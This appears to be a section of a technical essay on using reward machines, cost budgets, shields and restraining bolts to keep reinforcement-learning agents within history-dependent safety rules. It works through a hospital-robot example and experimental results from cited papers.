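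An expert's behaviour would reveal more. In the hallway, an expert goes to the button after eating the cookie. After pressing the button, it may try either room first. If it finds the blue room empty, it goes to the green one, and if it finds the green room empty, it goes to the blue one. These four patterns would force the SAT solver to use at least four machine states, as many as the perfect machine has.

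The proof of the guaranteed length might carry over. It requires that a history can still occur after a loop is cut out of it. With hidden states this could fail, because the cookie may have moved during the loop. But if the expert's own machine is perfect in the 2019 sense, the observation and machine state determine what can happen next, so the shortened history remains possible. The observer would still need a model of how observations follow one another. Shehab and colleagues haven't tried this, though in their 2026 paper they list a common account of both kinds of memory as a longer-term goal.

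## 2019 to 2026: using reward machines to keep an agent within limits

A reward machine can record whether an agent has broken a rule as well as how far it has got with a task. This is useful for rules that depend on the past. Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to a nurses' desk and must not enter a ward before disinfecting its wheels. If the robot is in the ward, its position alone doesn't show whether it has broken the rule, because that depends on whether it disinfected its wheels first.

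A machine for this rule needs two ordinary states, u₀ before the robot disinfects and u₁ afterwards. The designer then has to decide what happens when the robot could enter the ward, or has just entered it, while the machine is in u₀. The main options are a penalty, a budget for violations, and a shield that blocks actions that could lead to a violation.

### Why a penalty doesn't forbid

With a penalty, the label {ward} takes the machine from u₀ to a failure state, which ends the episode:

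δᵤ(u₀, {ward}) = u_fail and δᵣ(u₀, {ward}) = −P

Say that a delivery earns a reward of 1 and that γ = 0.9. The robot can choose between two routes. The short one takes 10 steps and passes the ward's open door, and on the last step the robot has a 5 per cent chance of skidding into the ward instead of reaching the desk. The long one goes by the disinfection station, takes 20 steps and always succeeds. The expected discounted rewards are

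short route: 0.9⁹ × (0.95 − 0.05P)

long route: 0.9¹⁹

Without a penalty, these come to 0.37 and 0.14. With a penalty of 10, the short route is still better, at 0.17. The long route becomes the better choice only when P exceeds (0.95 − 0.9¹⁰)/0.05, or about 12. This threshold depends on details that have little to do with how bad a violation is:

| Change to the example | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
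| None | 12.0 |
| A delivery earns 10 instead of 1 | 120 |
| The chance of skidding is 1% instead of 5% | 64 |
| The long route takes 40 steps instead of 20 | 18 |
| The discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9 | 0.9 |

A very large penalty can stop the robot from working. If the short route were the only one, any penalty above 19 would make standing still the best policy.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about a penalty of −100 for a collision. An agent may still collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if its value estimates are wrong in unfamiliar situations. Even if the hospital robot knows the reward machine, it must take the short route to learn how likely it is to skid, and it would enter the ward on about one in 20 of those trips.

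### Counting violations against a budget

A constrained Markov decision process keeps rewards and violations apart. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward r, and the agent has to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over episodes and d is the budget. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, computed the cost with a separate finite automaton. One function turns each step into a symbol, the automaton reads the symbol and changes state, and another function assigns a cost to the new state. This is a reward machine that outputs costs. For the ward, the cost is 1 when the robot enters before disinfecting and 0 otherwise.

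The designer no longer has to guess a penalty, but a budget above zero still permits violations. With d = 0.05, the robot can take the short route on every trip. Lowering the budget to d = 0.02 limits that route to 40 per cent of trips, for an average reward of about 0.23, and only d = 0 rules the route out.

Many methods enforce the budget by turning it back into a penalty that adjusts itself. The agent learns from r − λc, and λ rises while the measured cost is over budget and falls while it is under:

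λ ← max(0, λ + α(measured cost − d))

In the hospital, with d = 0.02, λ would hover around 12. When λ is below that value, the robot takes the short route and goes over budget. When λ is above it, the robot takes the long route and λ falls again. The robot keeps breaking the rule while λ is settling, and λ may never settle.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a penalty of this kind with a hard override, in control tasks where the agent also chooses how long to wait before acting again. It does not use a reward machine. The override replaced the agent's action whenever a check predicted a violation, so the violation rate was zero by construction. With the adjustable penalty, the rate was 7.95 per cent for a pendulum and 35.40 per cent for a simulated quadrotor. These rates had risen to about 43 and 59 per cent by the end of training, although the pendulum results varied very widely between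 runs.

A budget on the average cost also doesn't limit the cost of any single episode. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) argues that averaging makes it hard to work out which actions caused a violation. It adds the cost so far to the agent's state and applies a penalty based on that. A finite machine can do the same for small counts. If the robot may enter the ward undisinfected at most twice per shift, the machine needs a state for each number of entries so far.

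### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Let W be the set of pairs of an environment state and a machine state from which the agent can keep to the rule forever. The actions that the shield allows are

ν(s, u) = {a : every pair (s′, u′) that can follow lies in W}

In the hospital, the shield blocks the last step of the short route while the machine is in u₀, however small the chance of skidding. It must act earlier if the corridor past the ward is too narrow for the robot to turn round in, because the robot is committed to the route once it enters. Pairs that combine a corridor position with u₀ are then outside W, so the shield stops the robot at the entrance.

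The shield needs the machine state because a step that is unsafe before disinfecting is safe afterward. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a monitor, which tracks the relevant history, and a map from each observation and monitor state to the choices the agent may make. The monitor works like a reward machine's states and transitions, but the map gives permitted choices instead of rewards.

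### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* guides an agent with extra rewards instead of blocking its actions. The restraining bolt, named after a device that restricts robots in *Star Wars*, has different sensors from the agent and requires no knowledge of how the agent works. It tracks a temporal-logic rule with an automaton and sends the agent only the automaton's state and any reward for satisfying the rule.

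In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It can see where the people and the items are, but not who has already received what. The bolt also has access to each person's identity and age, and its rule is that everyone gets exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. With two guests, the robot learned to follow the rule after about a minute of simulation. In the game Breakout, two agents with different abilities used the same bolt to learn to clear the columns of bricks from left to right.

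De Giacomo and colleagues measured rewards and progress in their experiments, such as the number of items served correctly, but did not count violations. They say their method doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey during training or afterwards.

Their proof that the agent can learn an optimal policy from its sensors and the automaton state also seems to assume that the current values of the bolt's hidden features don't affect what happens next beyond what the agent already sees, because it drops those values from the calculation. This did no harm at the party, where people sat in known places. But if an adult and a child sometimes swapped seats between episodes, the robot would see the same room and automaton state in both cases, even though it should take the beer to a different table.

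### What happened when researchers counted violations

Quint and colleagues did count violations. In three Atari games, they compared penalties with blocking, using rules such as not moving in the same direction four times in a row. To block violations, their program checked before each move whether the agent's preferred action would take the automaton into a violating state. If so, it tried the agent's next choice. The table shows violations per 100 steps after training. The penalty column uses the setting with the fewest violations, and the blocking columns use the settings with the highest reward.

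| Game and rule | No enforcement | Penalty | Blocking in training only | Blocking in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: same direction four times | 13.59 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Breakout: moving back and forth | 0.12 | 0.0008 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Breakout: paddle too far from the ball | 13.40 | 6.15 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Seaquest: same direction four times | 9.74 | 2.71 | 8.30 | 0 |
| Seaquest: moving back and forth | 1.61 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 |
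| Space Invaders: same direction four times | 10.88 | 5.39 | 14.62 | 0 |
| Space Invaders: moving back and forth | 0.53 | 0 | 0.008 | 0 |

An eighth test, about keeping away from enemy bullets in Space Invaders, was uninformative because even the unrestricted agent never broke the rule.

The zeros in the last column follow from the method. The more useful finding is that blocking reduced reward only slightly in most of the tests. The clearest loss was under the paddle rule in Breakout, where the average score fell from 272 to 218. The column for blocking only during training shows that an agent doesn't necessarily learn a rule by being unable to break it. In Space Invaders, the agent trained this way broke one rule more often than an agent that had never been restricted, probably because blocking had kept it from experiencing the consequences of the actions it preferred.

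These rules are easy to enforce because the agent always has a permitted move and the program can check in advance which moves break the rule. Looking one step ahead in the automaton would not be enough for the hospital robot. Whether it skids depends on the floor, so its shield needs a model of the environment.

Penalties involved a sharper trade-off on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot from the 2020 experiments on handwritten machines. Without a penalty, the robot broke a rule against jerky joint movements about 83 times per episode and earned a reward of 1,555. The strongest penalty reduced violations to 17 per episode but cut the reward to 639.

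Quint and colleagues tested budgets in Safety Gym, where simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. Some agents also received the state of an automaton that tracked the distance to the nearest hazard. In 11 of the 12 environments, these agents accumulated less cost over all of training than agents with the same budget but no automaton state. In one of these environments, Car-Goal2, both kinds of agent earned at most about 2 per cent of an unrestricted agent's reward. An agent can therefore have few violations because it hardly attempts its task.

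### Shields when the state is hidden

Suppose the dispenser at the disinfection station is sometimes empty and the robot can't tell. After the robot uses it, two states are possible, one with clean wheels and one with dirty wheels. A shield that guarantees safety has to keep the robot out of the ward, because entering with dirty wheels would break the rule. If a green light comes on only when the dispenser has worked, seeing the light rules out the state with dirty wheels, and the shield can let the robot in.

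Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, applied this idea to deep reinforcement learning. Their shield tracks the belief support B, the set of environment states that are still possible. After action a and observation z, the new set is

B′ = {s′ : p(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and ω(z | s′) > 0}

The shield allows an action only if every set B′ that could result is still safe, meaning that some policy can avoid all forbidden states from there. The shields in the experiments also keep the agent out of dead ends, from which it can no longer reach its goal.

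This calculation depends on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. It also makes the memory finite. In the four-square corridor, the agent can reach infinitely many beliefs without seeing the goal, but the set of possible squares is always {1, 2, 4}.

The disadvantage is that the shield treats a one-in-a-million possibility the same as an even chance. In the tiger problem, either door could still hide the tiger after any number of reports, so a shield against the tiger would never let the agent open a door. Carr and colleagues describe a milder case in Evade, a grid where the agent has to escape a faster robot. The shield prevented collisions that were very unlikely anyway and barely improved the agent's reward.

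They trained agents on six grid tasks for 5,000 episodes each, with at most one violation per episode. These are the averages over the six tasks:

| Agent | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Giving an agent the set of possible states without a shield did not make it safe, because the set summarises the past and the agent still had to try actions to learn which were dangerous. The researchers phased the shield out by applying it with a falling probability, so the agent received some penalties while the shield still prevented most violations. The agent learned most of the rule this way, but five violations may be too many in a hospital.

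The shield often also helped the agents learn the task. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent moving at random without a shield hit a trap after about 12 steps. With the shield, it couldn't hit one, and it reached the exit after 47 steps on average. But a shield doesn't lead the agent to its goal. In Evade, random moves with a shield reached the exit in only 8 per cent of episodes, compared with about 1 per cent without it.

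The shield's guarantee depends on the model of possible transitions. For a rule that only forbids certain states, the guarantee still holds if the model includes transitions that never happen, though the shield will be stricter than necessary. But if the model omits a transition that does happen, the guarantee no longer holds. In the hospital example, a designer who didn't know that the dispenser could be empty would build a shield that lets the robot into the ward with dirty wheels.

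### Larger environments and several agents

Shields take a lot of computation because an environment with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible belief supports, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ for a maze with 65 states. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divided the environment into overlapping parts, computed a shield for each, and allowed only the actions that all the shields permitted.

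For a maze with 257 states, this reduced the computing time from 6,314 seconds to 1,504. For a pursuit task with 49,235 states, it took 4,601 seconds, while computing a single shield timed out. According to the abstract, the method works in environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle. But in the table of computing times, for tasks where both sizes are listed, the largest environment solved in parts is at most about five times the size of the largest solved whole.

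*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives each of several agents on a grid its own shield, based on what that agent can see. Shielded agents never collided in the experiments, but in some crowded grids with three agents that could see only one square around them, the shields couldn't always find a safe combination of moves. One of the two shield designs kept agents safe partly by making them stay where they were.

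### When the machine is in the wrong state

The belief support covers hidden parts of the environment, but the shield also needs the reward machine's current state to determine which rule applies. If the disinfection detector gives a false alarm, the reward machine moves from u₀ to u₁ and stays there. The penalty, the cost and the block apply only in u₀, so a single error turns off all three. With false alarms on 1 per cent of steps, this would happen on about 10 per cent of 10-step trips, twice the robot's chance of skidding. A missed detection is safer, because it only keeps a clean robot out of the ward.

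A cautious designer could treat the machine state as hidden too, and allow an action only if it is safe in every machine state that is still possible. But if a false alarm is always possible, the designer can never rule out u₀, so the robot can never enter. The designer then has to accept some risk, for example by letting the robot in when the probability of u₀ is below 1 per cent.

That probability has to be right, but Prob-IRM's belief update would make it too low if the sensor kept repeating the same false alarm. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) is an attempt to build shields for agents with unreliable perception.

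### Learning the rule itself

An agent that isn't given a rule has to learn it, usually by breaking it. ISA, for example, needs failed episodes to learn which events lead to its rejecting state, and such failures are harmless in a simulated office but can be dangerous in a hospital.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) learns a safety rule from recorded segments of behaviour, each labelled for safety. The model predicts whether a whole sequence of states and actions is safe, so the rule can depend on the past and nobody has to assign a number to each violation. Someone still has to supply the labelled examples, including unsafe ones.

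LRM could miss the rule if a violation brings a penalty of 12 but doesn't end the episode. Disinfecting doesn't change which labels can come next, so recording it wouldn't improve LRM's objective. The method then sets each of the machine's outputs to the average reward in the traces. If half of the robot's visits to the ward came before disinfecting, the machine would output −6 for every visit, which is wrong for both permitted and forbidden visits.

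### Reading a learned machine

Parac and colleagues call the structure of a reward machine interpretable, and a small machine does show which sequences of events earn a reward, which is hard to see in a neural network. Suppose some patients receive their medicine inside the ward, and the hospital's reward program doesn't check for disinfection when the robot enters and delivers in the same step. A machine learned from these rewards would have a transition from u₀ to success on {ward, delivered}, with a reward of 1. Someone reading the machine could notice that this route skips the disinfection station.

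The learner would not detect mistaken rewards, because it is designed to reproduce the rewards it is given. A reader also could not find a problem that has no corresponding event, such as the robot carrying germs from one bed to another.

Some learned machines are also misleading, like the neural reward machines that swap the names of events, and others are too large to read, like the 5,134-state automaton for Mini-hall. To test how much readability helps, researchers could plant errors in machines of different sizes, and in the same rewards written as ordinary code, then count how many people find them.

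Machines generated from plans have a related weakness. The maximally permissive machines of Varricchione and colleagues accept every plan that their description of the task allows. If the description doesn't require disinfecting before entering the ward, the machine will accept plans that skip it. A machine built from a single plan might have included the step by chance.

### Checking a machine automatically

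Since a reward machine is finite, a program can check it against a written rule. The program runs the learned machine and an automaton for the rule side by side and explores every pair of states they can reach together. For the ward, the learned machine has four states (u₀, u₁, success and failure) and the rule's automaton has three (not disinfected, disinfected and violated), so there are at most 12 pairs. From the starting pair, the label {ward, delivered} takes the learned machine to success and the rule's automaton to violated, which the program would report immediately.

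Such a check covers every sequence of the listed events, including sequences that never occurred in training. A learner that looks for the smallest machine can fill in whatever transitions keep the machine small for those sequences. Some of the reported errors may therefore involve sequences that can't happen, while others may involve possible sequences that the agent hasn't tried yet.

However, a correct machine doesn't guarantee a safe policy. A machine with a penalty of 10 would pass the check because it never rewards a violation, but the robot's best policy would still be to take the short route. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* points out that verifying the policy also requires a model of how the agent's actions affect the events in the rule. A program can then check the policy and the rule together, but the model has to include the wet floor outside the ward.
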